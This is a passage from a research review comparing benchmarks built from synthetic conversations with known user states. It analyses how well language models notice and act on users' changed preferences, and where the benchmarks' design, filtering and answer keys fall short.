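HorizonBench has no direct way to represent a preference that depends on context, which was one of the other explanations for Mei Ling's request. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such preferences. A language model gives each of 252 invented users eight context factors, such as people, places or tools, and a preference to go with each. One user, a researcher, wants help with a paper. When working with Dr Chen, the researcher wants the writing to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed before. When working with Dr Park, who favours computational methods, the researcher wants it to focus on those.

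The model plans a series of 13 sessions before it writes any dialogue. Two of the sessions before the final request share its context and preference, and two have a different context and the opposite preference. Two more, earlier in the series, have the same context as the final request but come from before the user's preference reversed. In each session a simulated user scores the assistant's replies from 1 to 10 and hints at what is wrong until a reply earns a 10.

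That loop ties the text to the preference more closely than HorizonBench does, because the user keeps reacting until the assistant satisfies the preference. When a preference has changed, at least one later session shows the new one, so a model has to work out which sessions reflect the current preference but doesn't have to infer it from a life event. Kim and colleagues still had people check that the conversations expressed the preferences, and revised about 9% of the histories by hand.

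Dey and colleagues set the quality of the evidence in advance. Their user simulator plans 10 to 14 sessions for each user and schedules the points at which a preference becomes uncertain or is revised. In one example, a user first prefers savoury food, then talks about trying local bakeries, and later says she has come to like sweet things. The benchmark has 25,006 turns in five languages, each with four possible replies. Two of the four use strategies that people accepted for that kind of evidence in the preference study described earlier, so asking the user can be a correct answer, which it can't be in HorizonBench.

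A label such as "uncertain" describes the conversation as well as the plan, so a reader can check it without knowing the user's state. Dey and colleagues used a panel of language models to filter out conversations that did not match their labels. On 500 dialogues, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.78 after correcting for chance.

Real people have some part in the states that Google's researchers use. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, describe a user's taste in films as a list of 128 numbers learned from the ratings that person gave on the website MovieLens. Each film i has a list of its own, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's estimated liking for the film, r_i. The simulated user then picks from a set S of suggested films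 with probability

P(i) = exp(r_i / T) / Σ_{j∈S} exp(r_j / T)

where a higher T makes the choice more random. This is the noisy choice rule from the section on mathematical results, extended to several options. Similar formulas govern how the user answers questions and criticises suggestions. ICER's recommender uses the same formulas in reverse, to update its beliefs about the user's taste by Bayes' rule. In the worked example the likelihood ratios had to come from outside the conversation, but here the designers know them exactly, at least for the user's choices.

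Once the choices are made, templates turn them into plain sentences, and a language model rewrites those sentences. Ryu and colleagues generated 100,000 dialogues this way. In a comparison of 600 of them, raters preferred the rewritten version overall 84% of the time and the template version 8%.

The rewriting also adds information that nobody set in advance. In one dialogue, the template has the user ask for something "less romantic". The language model, instructed to explain each choice briefly, adds that the user isn't in the mood for love stories. The user's taste was fixed before the dialogue began and contains nothing about mood, but anyone who believed the added reason would expect the user to want romance another day.

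Wang and colleagues use known states to train assistants rather than test them. In Mind2Dialogue, a language model updates a record of the user's state at every turn, storing slow-changing entries such as values separately from short-lived ones such as mood. The user's next message and the reply from an assistant called the Oracle are both based on this record, which the Oracle can see in full. A student model then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the visible conversation alone.

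This works well when the conversation contains enough clues about the user's state. When it doesn't, the student cannot learn which reply is right for this user. With enough training data, it instead learns to give each reply as often as the Oracle gave it to simulated users with the same visible conversation. If most simulated users who ask for a confidence jolt want action plans, the student will tend to send action plans, regardless of what real users want.

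Chao and colleagues build each test in STALE around one fact about the user, which concerns one of 104 attributes such as city, bedtime or debts. One language model writes a remark that supports the fact. Another writes a later remark that makes the fact false without explicitly contradicting it, then checks, under separate instructions, that the conflict is real and not too obvious. The two remarks are then placed in longer conversations, which are mixed with up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation.

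Some of the tests change the fact itself, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Others change something connected to it, as with the cyclist's broken leg. General knowledge is usually, but not always, enough to decide these cases, so the answers are more reliable than HorizonBench's. In one unclear case, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as evidence that the user has moved away. A reader would have to know that bark scorpions don't live in Oregon, and even then might think the user was on holiday. Experts reviewed every test, but each test contains only one sudden change, so STALE doesn't test a series of changes like Mei Ling's three events in two months.

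*PERMA* (2026) also builds histories from events in date order. It tests whether an assistant's memory can connect related events into a consistent picture of the user, including when the user's wording varies or the events span several areas of life.

| Design | Fixed before the text | What the state or label is for |
|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | Preferences over six months and the event behind each change | Marking the reply that fits the current preference |
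| CUPID | Pairs of contexts and preferences | Checking whether a model infers the preference for this context |
| Dey and colleagues' benchmark | Whether evidence is established, uncertain or revised | Deciding whether to act, ask or adjust |
| ICER | A taste in films, learned from real ratings | Producing consistent recommendation dialogues |
| Mind2Dialogue | A state that the simulator updates before each message | Writing replies for a student model to learn from |
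| STALE | One fact and a later remark that makes it false | Checking whether a model drops the outdated fact |
| PERMA | A series of events in date order | Testing whether memory stays consistent |

### What is known by construction

For every HorizonBench user, the records contain:

- the value of each preference at each conversation
- the date of each change, the old value and the event recorded as its cause
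- the date when the user last expressed each preference

These facts about the invented user are true only within the fiction. The same applies to the cause of the change, since no experiment shows that Mei Ling would have gone on wanting stories if she had stayed out of politics. The other designs guarantee less about change. ICER's users keep the same taste throughout a dialogue, and Mind2Dialogue revises the state at each turn without requiring a separate event to cause the change.

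The generated text may not express the recorded state. In the April version of *HorizonBench*, the reply marked as a step-by-step action plan contained no steps. It told Mei Ling to picture the Liberty Bell and gave her a mantra to say on air. A reader who had correctly inferred that she now wanted a plan could easily have rejected this reply. By November, Li and colleagues had replaced it with the three lines on a card. Some early replies had the opposite fault and stated the recorded value outright, with phrases such as "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6".

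Even when the text is faithful, a reader may be unable to infer the state from it. The generator only has to find an event that could explain a given change, whereas the reader has to work out the change from the event. For example, a run for City Council explains a new preference for action plans, but it would explain a preference for quick tips just as well, or for sympathy after a long day of campaigning. The language model wrote down its reason for choosing action plans, but the reader doesn't see it.

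Generating conversations from a known state also doesn't show that real people behave like the simulated users. HorizonBench's mix of occasions and rate of change are partly based on data from people, but a language model determines which preference follows which event and how a person with that preference would write. Ryu and colleagues point out that a simulator can fail because a single user acts as no real person would, or because the group as a whole is unlike the population even though each user is believable. The second failure is hard to notice by reading conversations one at a time. For example, *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that users' interests in LoCoMo, an earlier set of generated long-term dialogues, drifted at little more than a quarter of the rate measured in real users.

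## Experiments on conversations with known user states

Suppose a model answers Mei Ling's request for a confidence jolt with the story about City Hall. It may have retrieved her preference for stories from September but missed the change in November. Or it may have failed to find the September conversation and chosen the story because it sounded encouraging. Fixing the first failure requires better inference about how running for office might change someone's preferences, and fixing the second requires better search over a long history. One answer can't show which failure occurred, so a diagnostic evaluation uses many questions, arranged to make the two failures produce different patterns of answers.

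### Telling a missed change from a lost preference

The outdated option is there for this purpose. A model that never found the September conversation has no particular reason to prefer the story to the other three wrong replies, so it should choose the outdated option in about 25% of its errors. A model that found September and missed the change should choose it almost every time. If a share m of a model's errors are missed changes, and the rest fall evenly on the four wrong replies, the outdated option's share of all errors is

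m + (1 − m)/4

A rate of 25% then suggests no missed changes, while a rate of 62.5% suggests that missed changes account for half the errors.

Comparing scores on questions about changed and unchanged preferences gives separate evidence. Both require a model to find something the user said weeks or months ago, but only questions about changed preferences also require an update. A model that searched badly but updated well would score about the same on both.

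The explicit and implicit rewrites also help identify the cause of the model's errors, since they change only the wording. If plainer wording removed the errors, the model would be having trouble understanding what the user said.

Logs from real users don't allow these comparisons. Researchers couldn't tell which reply was outdated or which questions belonged in the changed group. They could compare users who state their preferences plainly with users who hint, but those are different people who probably want different things. Dey and colleagues also point out that a test of choice needs several replies to the same message, and a log contains only the reply that the assistant sent.

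### Results for 25 models

In the November 2026 version of HorizonBench, Li and colleagues report results for 25 models on 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each model received the full history. The average score was 26.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five replies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%, and gpt-5-mini scored lowest at 12.5%. Newer models have since overtaken most of these 25, and a later test in the same paper includes two of the newer ones.

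On average, the models were 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones (25.1% and 27.9% after rounding). They chose the outdated option in 29.2% of their errors on changed preferences. Both effects are small, but every model was less accurate on changed preferences and chose the outdated option in more than 25% of its errors on them. The margin above 25% was statistically significant for 23 models. Because questions about the same user may not be independent, Li and colleagues also resampled whole users. The 95% interval was 1.1 to 4.2 points for the accuracy gap and 26.9% to 31.4% for the outdated option's share of errors.

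They conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user prefers now are separate capabilities, and that current models lack the second. The results for these 25 models support the first claim better than the second. Putting 29.2% into the formula gives m = 5.6%, or about one error in eighteen. The models also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong. If changes in preference had not lowered scores, the average would have been less than two points higher. Most of the errors therefore have a cause other than changes in preference.

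The formula may miss some failures to update, because the outdated option only catches models that ignore a change in the user's preference. A model might infer that running for City Council had changed what Mei Ling wants, rule out the story, and then wrongly guess that she wants quick tips. That answer looks like an ordinary error, even though the model has failed to work out her current preference.

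### One set of questions behind most of the effect

Three language models wrote the conversations, and the results depend heavily on which one did.

| Model that wrote the conversations | Questions | Accuracy gap on changed preferences | Outdated option's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | −2.9 points | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | −2.8 points | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | −2.5 points | 24.6% |

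By the same formula, missed changes account for about 18% of the errors on the questions o3 wrote, 1% on Claude's and none on Gemini's. Nearly all of the excess over 25% comes from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the total. In April, Li and colleagues reported that models chose the outdated option in more than a third of their errors, so the November result is weaker on average and more uneven.

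It is unclear why models choose the old preference so often in o3's conversations. Repetition doesn't explain it, because the old preference comes up about as often in Gemini's histories (3.8 times on average) as in o3's (3.6 times). In all three sets, the new preference comes up more than twice as often as the old one, so models aren't simply repeating the preference mentioned most often.

Li and colleagues have several replies. The accuracy gap is about the same size in all three sets, so that part of the finding doesn't depend on o3. Models also did no better on conversations written by a model from the same family. In the April version, Claude models scored 4.8 points lower on Claude's questions than on the others, and OpenAI's models scored 2.6 points lower on o3's. Models are therefore unlikely to have been recognising a family style, though a quirk in o3's writing could still mislead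 every model equally. Their best reply is that, in the test with newer models, a plain statement of the change raised accuracy on Gemini's questions too.

A model's score also varies with which model wrote the questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and old model, scored 55.1% on o3's questions and 23.3% on Gemini's. Overall it scored 32.5%, against 13.5% for the much more capable gpt-5. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at following a user's preferences, but the 32-point gap between two question sets built to the same plan suggests that a good part of a model's score reflects how the questions were written.

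### What the filter does to the scores

The filter kept only the 9.4% of candidate questions that five models all got wrong without the full history, so the usual reference point of 20% is misleading.

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, which is worse than random guessing. In April, Li and colleagues attributed this to models favoring the outdated option. But eight of those ten also scored below 20% on unchanged preferences, where there is no outdated option. The filter is a more likely explanation. It removes questions where the most natural reply is correct, so a model that ignores the history and picks the most natural reply will usually be wrong.

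Four of the 25 models also served in the filter, so they had answered all 4,245 questions incorrectly without the full history. With the full history, they scored between 15.3% (o4-mini) and 25.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). For these models, even a score below 20% may mean the history helped.

Li and colleagues reply that the pattern doesn't depend on the filter. Without the four filter models, all 21 remaining models still do worse on changed preferences and choose the outdated option more than 25% of the time. They also tried a looser filter, which kept any question that at least three of the five models got wrong. Average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The accuracy gap stayed at 2.5 points, and the outdated option made up 54.3% of errors.

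This answers the worry that the strict filter created the gap. It also confirms that the absolute scores reflect the filter as much as the models, because the same model can score 53% or 74% depending on how many filter models have to fail. The 54.3% is harder to interpret, because the other wrong replies may be easier to dismiss under the looser filter. Models would then choose the outdated option in a larger share of their errors even if they missed no more changes than before. In that case, 25% would be the wrong baseline, and the formula would overestimate the number of missed changes.

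### Shorter histories and different wording

If the models mainly struggle to find things in a long history, a shorter history should help. In one variant, the user last expressed the preference at most 14 days before the question. Li and colleagues made the explicit and implicit rewrites from the conversations behind o3's 981 questions. The figures below are averages over the 25 models.

| Conversations | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct, changed preferences | Gap in points | Outdated option's share of errors |
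|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3's original wording | 28.9% | 26.0% | −2.9 | 38.2% |
| Short histories | 31.4% | 25.7% | −5.7 | 47.7% |
| Explicit rewrite | 29.0% | 27.2% | −1.8 | 49.7% |
| Implicit rewrite | 28.6% | 25.0% | −3.6 | 58.8% |

With short histories, accuracy was 2.5 points higher on unchanged preferences and no higher on changed ones. This would be expected if updating is a difficulty separate from search, because having less text to search doesn't help a model infer how an event changed someone's preferences. All 25 models did worse on questions about changed preferences. However, the short histories came with a new set of 1,778 questions, only 233 of them about changed preferences, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

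Replacing hints with plain statements raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on changed preferences and 0.4 on unchanged ones, so indirect wording explains few of the errors. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences did narrow, however, and it disappeared in nine of the 25 models.

Models chose the outdated option more often after either rewrite than with the original wording. This is odd because the original should fall between the explicit and implicit versions, as it does for accuracy. Something about the rewriting, other than how plainly the user speaks, must have made the old preference more attractive. It may be safer to compare the two rewrites with each other. In that comparison, the implicit wording raised the outdated option's share of errors by nine points.

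### Two newer models and one added sentence

In the most informative experiment in the November version, Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-6-astra and Google's gemini-4-argon on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them several versions of each conversation history. One was the full history, with a median length of 117,000 tokens. Another, about 5,300 tokens long, contained only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. Li and colleagues could select these conversations using the generator's records, whereas with an ordinary log somebody would have to guess which ones mattered.

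In a further version, the user added one sentence to the conversation about the event. Mei Ling would say that, after announcing her campaign, she now preferred emotional support structured as step-by-step action plans.

| What the model received | gpt-6-astra: correct | gpt-6-astra: outdated option | gemini-4-argon: correct | gemini-4-argon: outdated option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
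| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| The model's own notes | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

(The columns for the outdated option give its share of all answers, including correct ones.)

Removing 95% of the text while keeping the relevant conversations did not help either model. It should have raised their scores if they had been failing to find those conversations. Telling the models what had changed raised scores by 22 points for gpt-6-astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for gemini-4-argon (3 to 19). These results are much better evidence than the 2.7-point gap that the models have a separate difficulty with updating, because each comparison uses the same questions and replies and changes only what the model receives.

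The newer models' errors also fit the diagnosis better. With the full history, the outdated option accounts for 41% of gpt-6-astra's errors and 53% of gemini-4-argon's, compared with an average of 29.2% for the older models. Missed changes may make up a larger share because the newer models make fewer errors of other kinds.

An extra sentence might help whatever its content, so Li and colleagues tried two substitutes on 195 of the questions. One paraphrased the new preference without using its key words, to test whether models were only matching words in the sentence to words in a reply. The other said that the user had cleared her email inbox. For gpt-6-astra, the paraphrase added 16.9 points and the inbox sentence added nothing. For gemini-4-argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox sentence 4.6, and neither gain is clearly different from zero. The diagnosis is therefore convincing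 for gpt-6-astra but tentative for gemini-4-argon, where much of the 11-point gain could come from adding any sentence.

The sentence stating the change may also supply information that the history didn't contain. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of the change, it raised gpt-6-astra's accuracy from 20.2% to 46.8%. People who read about the event could usually pick the recorded value (see the next section), but some of the gain may still come from questions that no reader could have answered with certainty from the history alone.

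The other 91 questions avoid most of this problem because a later conversation had already expressed the new preference. On these questions, the sentence raised gpt-6-astra's score from 35.2% to 51.6% and gemini-4-argon's from 65.9% to 75.8%. Both models already had evidence of the new preference but made better use of it when the sentence stated it explicitly.

Even when a short text spelled out the change, gpt-6-astra got half the questions wrong, and in almost half of those errors it chose the outdated option. One possible cause is that models are more likely to choose an old preference when it is mentioned close to the question. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested this. In one of its dialogues, a user switches from visual learning to reading, and a later message mentions visual learning again, explicitly as something no longer current. Moving that mention closer to the question, without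 changing the words or the number of mentions, raised the rate at which a small Qwen model gave the old answer from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old answer.

Something similar may have happened to gpt-6-astra. Cutting the history to the relevant conversations brought the old preference closer to the question, and the model chose the outdated option 38.0% of the time instead of 29.5%. The cut also brought the evidence of the change closer, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, some outdated answers come from the position of the text in the history and have little to do with the model's understanding of how people change.

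### Why better search and memory did not help

Rather than read the whole conversation history, many assistants search it for passages related to the current request or keep a store of facts about the user. Li and colleagues tried selecting parts of the history by matching keywords, matching meaning and taking the most recent messages. Each method lowered the accuracy of every model they tried it on. Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and stores them, did about as well as using the full history.

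This is unsurprising given the benchmark's design. A search for how Mei Ling likes to be supported will find the conversation in which she asks for more stories. The conversation about her candidacy doesn't mention support, so there is little for a search to match. An assistant would have to work out the consequences of the event when she mentions it, or check for recent events before using an old preference.

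Taking notes did not solve this problem. Li and colleagues had both newer models read the relevant conversations and write up to 400 words about the user, with instructions to record any preference that had changed and why. The models then answered from their notes. Compared with reading the conversations directly, accuracy fell by 5.5 points for gpt-6-astra and 16 points for gemini-4-argon, and both chose the outdated option nearly a third of the time. A model can easily note in September that the user likes stories, but nothing in the November conversations prompts it to delete that note.

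Memory systems also have trouble with preferences that expire. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether models stop relying on a short-term interest once it has passed, using patterns of changing preference from a million records of real users' activity. GPT-5.5 with a written memory relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time, and Mem0 with a search step did so 51.4% of the time. Searches keep returning facts that match the topic even after they have stopped being true.

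### The same contrast in STALE and CUPID

In STALE, general knowledge usually settles whether a later remark has made an earlier fact false, so a missed change is harder to excuse than in HorizonBench. Chao and colleagues asked about each change in different ways, including direct questions, such as whether the user still lived in Seattle, and practical requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one but could be answered well only by knowing which was true.

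When both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as the user's city, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the outdated fact in 76.0% of direct questions but acted on the new one in only 39.0% of practical requests. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 92.0% and 71.0%. When the request assumed the old fact was still true, the rates for practical requests fell to 4.0% for Qwen and 30.0% for Gemini. The models could often report the right information when asked, but didn't use it when planning a reply.

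Chao and colleagues traced part of this failure in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. On direct questions, LightMem's search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the system still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those cases. When new evidence first arrived, the system often had the old fact among its closest matches, but it marked only 3.3% of those old facts as needing an update. Both facts then stayed in memory, and a search for the topic usually ranked the old one first.

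They also built a prototype that decides which older facts to keep, replace or retire whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. When the two remarks concerned the same attribute, however, it handled only 32.0% of the practical requests correctly, so the prototype was better at keeping the record up to date than at getting the model to act on it.

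When Kim and colleagues gave ten older models only the CUPID sessions that reflected the user's current preference, scores for inferring that preference rose by roughly 20 to 30 points. GPT-4o's score rose from 43.0 to 65.8 out of 100. The equivalent step in HorizonBench did not help the two newer models. One reason for the difference is that CUPID's users always show a new preference in a later session, so the conversations contain evidence of it. Another is that Kim and colleagues also removed the sessions showing the old preference, whereas the relevant conversations in HorizonBench include them. The gain in CUPID therefore came both from not having to search for the relevant sessions and from not having to decide which preference was current.

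Changed preferences were the easiest kind in CUPID for eight of the ten models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to rely on the most recent sessions, which is where a new preference appears. That tendency would not help with Mei Ling, whose most recent statement about structure was her request for stories, so success with changes that users express is weak evidence that a model can detect changes they don't mention.

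### Choosing a good reply and writing one

In every HorizonBench question, a model chooses among finished replies, but assistants normally write their own. In October 2026, Dey and colleagues compared the two tasks using eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and several small open models. They classified the evidence for each preference as established, uncertain or revised, and accepted the strategies that people had favoured in each case. For uncertain preferences, they accepted asking, checking and offering options. For revised preferences, they also accepted openly adjusting to the change.

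In the first task, a model chose among four replies, two of which used acceptable strategies. In the second, the model wrote a reply, and a panel of language models identified the reply's main strategy.

| Evidence for the preference | Chose an acceptable strategy | Wrote a reply with one | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% | 7 |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% | 45 |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% | 36 |

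When a user who prefers savoury food mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, most of these models can pick out the reply that asks what she is in the mood for. But when they write their own reply, they usually recommend something savoury.

The two columns aren't on the same scale, since random guessing would score 50% in the first task. If models can identify the correct answer in some cases and guess in the rest, a score of 82.4% means that they can identify it about 65% of the time. Correcting for guessing in this way reduces the gap from 45 points to 28 for uncertain preferences and from 36 to 19 for revised ones, and eliminates it for established preferences.

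In written replies, the models did much worse on uncertain and revised preferences than if they had picked one of the five strategies at random. Random choice would be right 60% of the time for uncertain preferences, where three strategies are acceptable, and 80% of the time for revised ones, where four are. The models did worse because they usually acted directly on the preference they had. This was the main strategy in 83% of replies when the preference was established, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when it had been revised. The same habit largely explains their high score on established preferences, where acting directly is right.

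Some of these failures depend on how one scores a mixed reply. Dey and colleagues score only the more prominent strategy in a reply, so they count just one part of a reply that suggests a savoury tart and then asks whether the user would like something sweet. Many users would be happy with such a reply. When the researchers instead accepted any reply that contained an acceptable strategy, the gaps fell to 33 points for uncertain preferences and 26 for revised ones, and the gap for established preferences largely disappeared. This scoring is lenient, because a model could pass by adding a question to every reply.

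When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, the models followed it on 95% of turns. Telling them only how reliable each preference was, and letting them choose the strategy, made almost no difference. Worked examples improved results slightly on revised preferences (by 4.7 points) but lowered them on established ones (by 3.4 points), perhaps because the models became more cautious about everything.

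A model could fail Mei Ling in a third way, by finding September, realising that her campaign has probably changed what she wants, and then writing a story anyway. HorizonBench can't detect this failure because it gives full marks for picking the right reply from a list. Its scores may therefore overstate the share of users who would get a suitable reply in practice, particularly when the evidence is unclear and the best reply is a question.

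Dey and colleagues looked for the source of the problem inside four open models. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity correctly classified a preference as established, uncertain or revised 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Another classifier could predict the strategy the model was about to use. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and suppressing or strengthening the preference signal hardly affected the replies. The information seems to be present but to have little influence on what the model writes.

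They then trained the models with a reward for matching the strategies people had preferred for each kind of evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning on reply quality raised the share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward based on the strategy the classifier detected inside the model raised it to 65.5%, on invented users who did not appear in training.

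## Whether readers can recover the state from a generated conversation

In HorizonBench's records, Mei Ling wants action plans by December, and this is certain because the generator set that preference. Someone who reads her conversations still may not be able to infer it. A generator could record that a user's favourite colour is green, write six months of chat that never mentions colour, and mark every other answer wrong. That question would be unfair even though its label is true. A question is answerable if a careful reader of the history could arrive at the designated value, and choosing the state first doesn't guarantee this.

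This objection applies especially to HorizonBench, because its users don't say what an event has changed and a model can't ask. A model that sends Mei Ling the story may be marked wrong even though its inference was reasonable.

### The early human checks

In April 2026, Li and colleagues reported two rounds of checks in which three trained annotators answered each question. The annotators reviewed the user's profile and history, identified the preference being tested, compared the five replies, chose one and explained their choice in writing. A majority of the three chose the designated reply on 63.7% of about 400 questions in the first round and on 56.4% of 516 questions in the second. Chance-corrected agreement among the annotators fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

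People with the history in front of them therefore disagreed with the answer key on more than a third of the questions. Li and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about what the user currently preferred, and the models' errors to outdated preferences. But if a history supports several readings, ambiguity can also explain why a model chooses a different one from the answer key. Li and colleagues also pointed out that at least one of the three annotators chose the designated reply on 81% of the second-round questions, but at least one of three people guessing at random among five replies would do so 49% of the time.

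Judging by the annotators' written reasons, faulty questions were a second cause. Some replies were near-paraphrases of each other. One invented user was supposed to want a moderate investment in research, but the reply marked correct didn't mention research and one of the wrong replies did. Replies meant for a user who didn't want to carpool suggested carpooling.

In November, Li and colleagues explained that both rounds had used earlier versions of the generator, and said they had since fixed three kinds of fault: options that paraphrased each other, replies that didn't express their intended value, and replies that stated a numerical value outright. The figures of 56% and 64% are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the released questions. They also can't serve as a human baseline, which is how Li and colleagues used them in April, because the people and the models had answered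 different questions.

The fourth problem on April's list, which the November list of repairs leaves out, is that some attributes are matters of interpretation. When the designated value for "positivity level" was "positive", annotators split between a warm anecdote and some practical encouragement, both of which were positive. Li and colleagues regarded this as inherent subjectivity rather than a generation error. Better instructions to the generator wouldn't remove it, so some of the released questions probably still have two good answers.

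### A new check on the released questions

For the November version of HorizonBench, Li and colleagues separately tested two requirements, that the new value follows from the life event and that the correct reply expresses that value. They didn't ask people to read whole histories, because a history is about as long as a 400-page book.

For the first condition, they sampled 60 questions about changed preferences, 20 from each of the three models that wrote the conversations. Three annotators saw the user's profile, the preference under test, its earlier value and the user's messages about the life event. They then chose which of five values described the user after the event. For Mei Ling, an annotator would learn that she used to like storytelling, read her messages about running for City Council, and choose among the five structures in her question.

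A majority of the three annotators chose the designated value on 52 of the 60 questions (86.7%), and all three did on 42 (70%). Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79. With 60 questions, the 95% interval for the majority's score is roughly 76% to 93%. On the 36 questions where the life event was the history's only evidence of the change, the majority was right 83.3% of the time.

This is good evidence that the new values aren't arbitrary. On most questions, the annotators agree on the value in the records, even though the event might also have explained other values. One reason may be that the language model generates the event and the new value together, using the same common associations as the annotators. Shared associations are enough to make a question answerable, whether or not real people change in the same way.

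The annotators chose among the names of values and never saw the replies. For the second condition, Li and colleagues had two language models read the 5,000 replies to 1,000 questions one at a time and choose from five possible values. gpt-6-astra chose the value that the reply was written to express 81.6% of the time, and gemini-4-argon did so 82.0% of the time.

Each model therefore matched nearly one reply in five to some other value. Some of these cases must be the models' mistakes, and a reader can settle others by comparing all five replies. The rest are a problem because a wrong reply that seems to express the correct value gives the question two right answers. If faults in the events and faults in the replies occur independently, about 71% of questions about changed preferences have neither (0.867 × 0.82). This is a rough estimate, and showing people the event conversation with the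 five actual replies would give a firmer one.

Three annotators rated almost all of the released questions (4,235) on whether the reply fitted the situation, whether the conversation flowed realistically and whether the assistant's character stayed consistent. More than 99% of the ratings were positive, but a conversation can meet all three criteria without making the user's preference clear.

### Whether the event changed anything

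All 60 questions in the value study involved a changed preference, and the annotators had the responsible event in front of them. They had to decide what the preference had become, but not whether it had changed. (An annotator who guessed that it had changed could also rule out the earlier value, which raises the score for random guessing from 20% to 25%.)

A reader of the full history has to decide which events matter. The fire, for example, didn't change Mei Ling's preference for stories. But an annotator who saw her messages about it might well have chosen action plans too, since she had a damaged restaurant to deal with. The study included no questions of this kind, so it can't show whether people can tell which events change a preference.

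When the text doesn't clearly show whether a preference has changed, a reader has to rely on how often preferences change in general. That could mean the generator's 15% chance of a change per life event, or the 59% of the benchmark's questions that are about a changed preference. The two figures are compatible because one is a rate per event, the other is a share of questions, and several events can occur before a question. The generator also has a setting that makes it ask about changed preferences more often, and the filter on candidate questions may not have kept the original proportions, so a reader who knows the rate per event still doesn't know how common changes are in the test.

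Suppose only one event could have changed the preference, and the new value would be obvious if it had. A reader who starts with a 15% probability that the preference changed gives the old value 85% and answers with it. This reader would prefer the new value only after judging the event at least 5.7 times (85/15) as typical of events that change the preference as of events that don't. A reader who starts with 59% prefers the new value before weighing the details of the event.

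Even after further events, the old value may still be the most likely. Suppose there are four events, each with a 15% chance of changing this preference, and each pointing to a different new value. The old value then has a probability of 52%. The remaining 48% is divided among the four new values, with 15% for the most recent event's value. Even if all four events pointed to the same new value, its probability would be only 48%. The 15% is a generous assumption, because the chance that an event changes any one preference is usually lower.

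The assumed rate also strongly affects the score. The table compares three imaginary readers who remember everything the user said and understand every reply. When they correctly assume that a preference has changed, they infer the new value as often as the majority did in the value study.

| Reader | Correct, changed preferences | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
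| Assumes that preferences stay the same | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Assumes that every relevant event changes them | 87% | 0% | 51% |
| Can tell which events change them | 87% | 100% | 92% |

The first reader keeps the old value, which is the best policy when events seldom change anything and give no sign of when they do. This reader would still do far worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and would choose the outdated option in every error on the changed ones. Li and colleagues treat both patterns as signs of a failure to update, but the patterns could also come from a sensible expectation that most events change little.

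This mismatch does not explain the low scores of the 25 older models, however. A reader who trusted the low rate would answer nearly all the questions about unchanged preferences correctly, but those models averaged 27.9% on them, hardly better than on changed ones. The mismatch matters more for gpt-6-astra, which chose the outdated option in a larger share of its errors. It also makes the test with one added sentence harder to interpret, because that sentence removes any doubt that a change took place, which would help even an ideal reader.

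Researchers could test this directly by showing annotators a mixture of events, including many that did not change the preference, and asking first whether the preference had changed and then what it had become.

### The questions on which all three annotators agreed

Ambiguity about the new value explains little of the models' poor performance. Li and colleagues checked this on the 42 questions for which all three annotators chose the designated value. The models should do much better on these questions if ambiguity caused most of their errors, but with the full history, the 25 older models averaged 29.9%, compared with 25.1% on all changed preferences. They chose the outdated option in 29.8% of their errors on these questions, almost the same share as on the whole benchmark.

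Of the two newer models, gpt-6-astra answered 33.3% of the 42 questions correctly and gemini-4-argon answered 76.2%. Gemini-4-argon's result is the best evidence so far that the full questions are answerable. It had to work from the whole history, without being told the earlier value or which conversation to read. With only 42 questions, the 95% interval for its score is wide, from about 61% to 87%, but even the lower end is far above the 20% expected from guessing.

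When the models received only the relevant conversations and the user stated the change, the scores rose to 57.1% for gpt-6-astra and 83.3% for gemini-4-argon. Gemini-4-argon still missed 7 of the 42 (17%), although it had the answer in plain words. That rate is close to the 18% of replies that it couldn't match to their recorded values, so unclear replies may explain many of these errors.

The comparison with people is uneven because the annotators read one conversation that Li and colleagues had picked out, while the models had to find it among well over a hundred others. People might have missed some of the same events if they had read the whole history. All 42 questions also involve a changed preference, as do the 200 questions Li and colleagues used to test the newer models on different versions of the history. A model that assumed every life event changes what people want would do well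 on both sets, and its mistakes would appear only on questions about unchanged preferences.

### Scoring against the best possible inference

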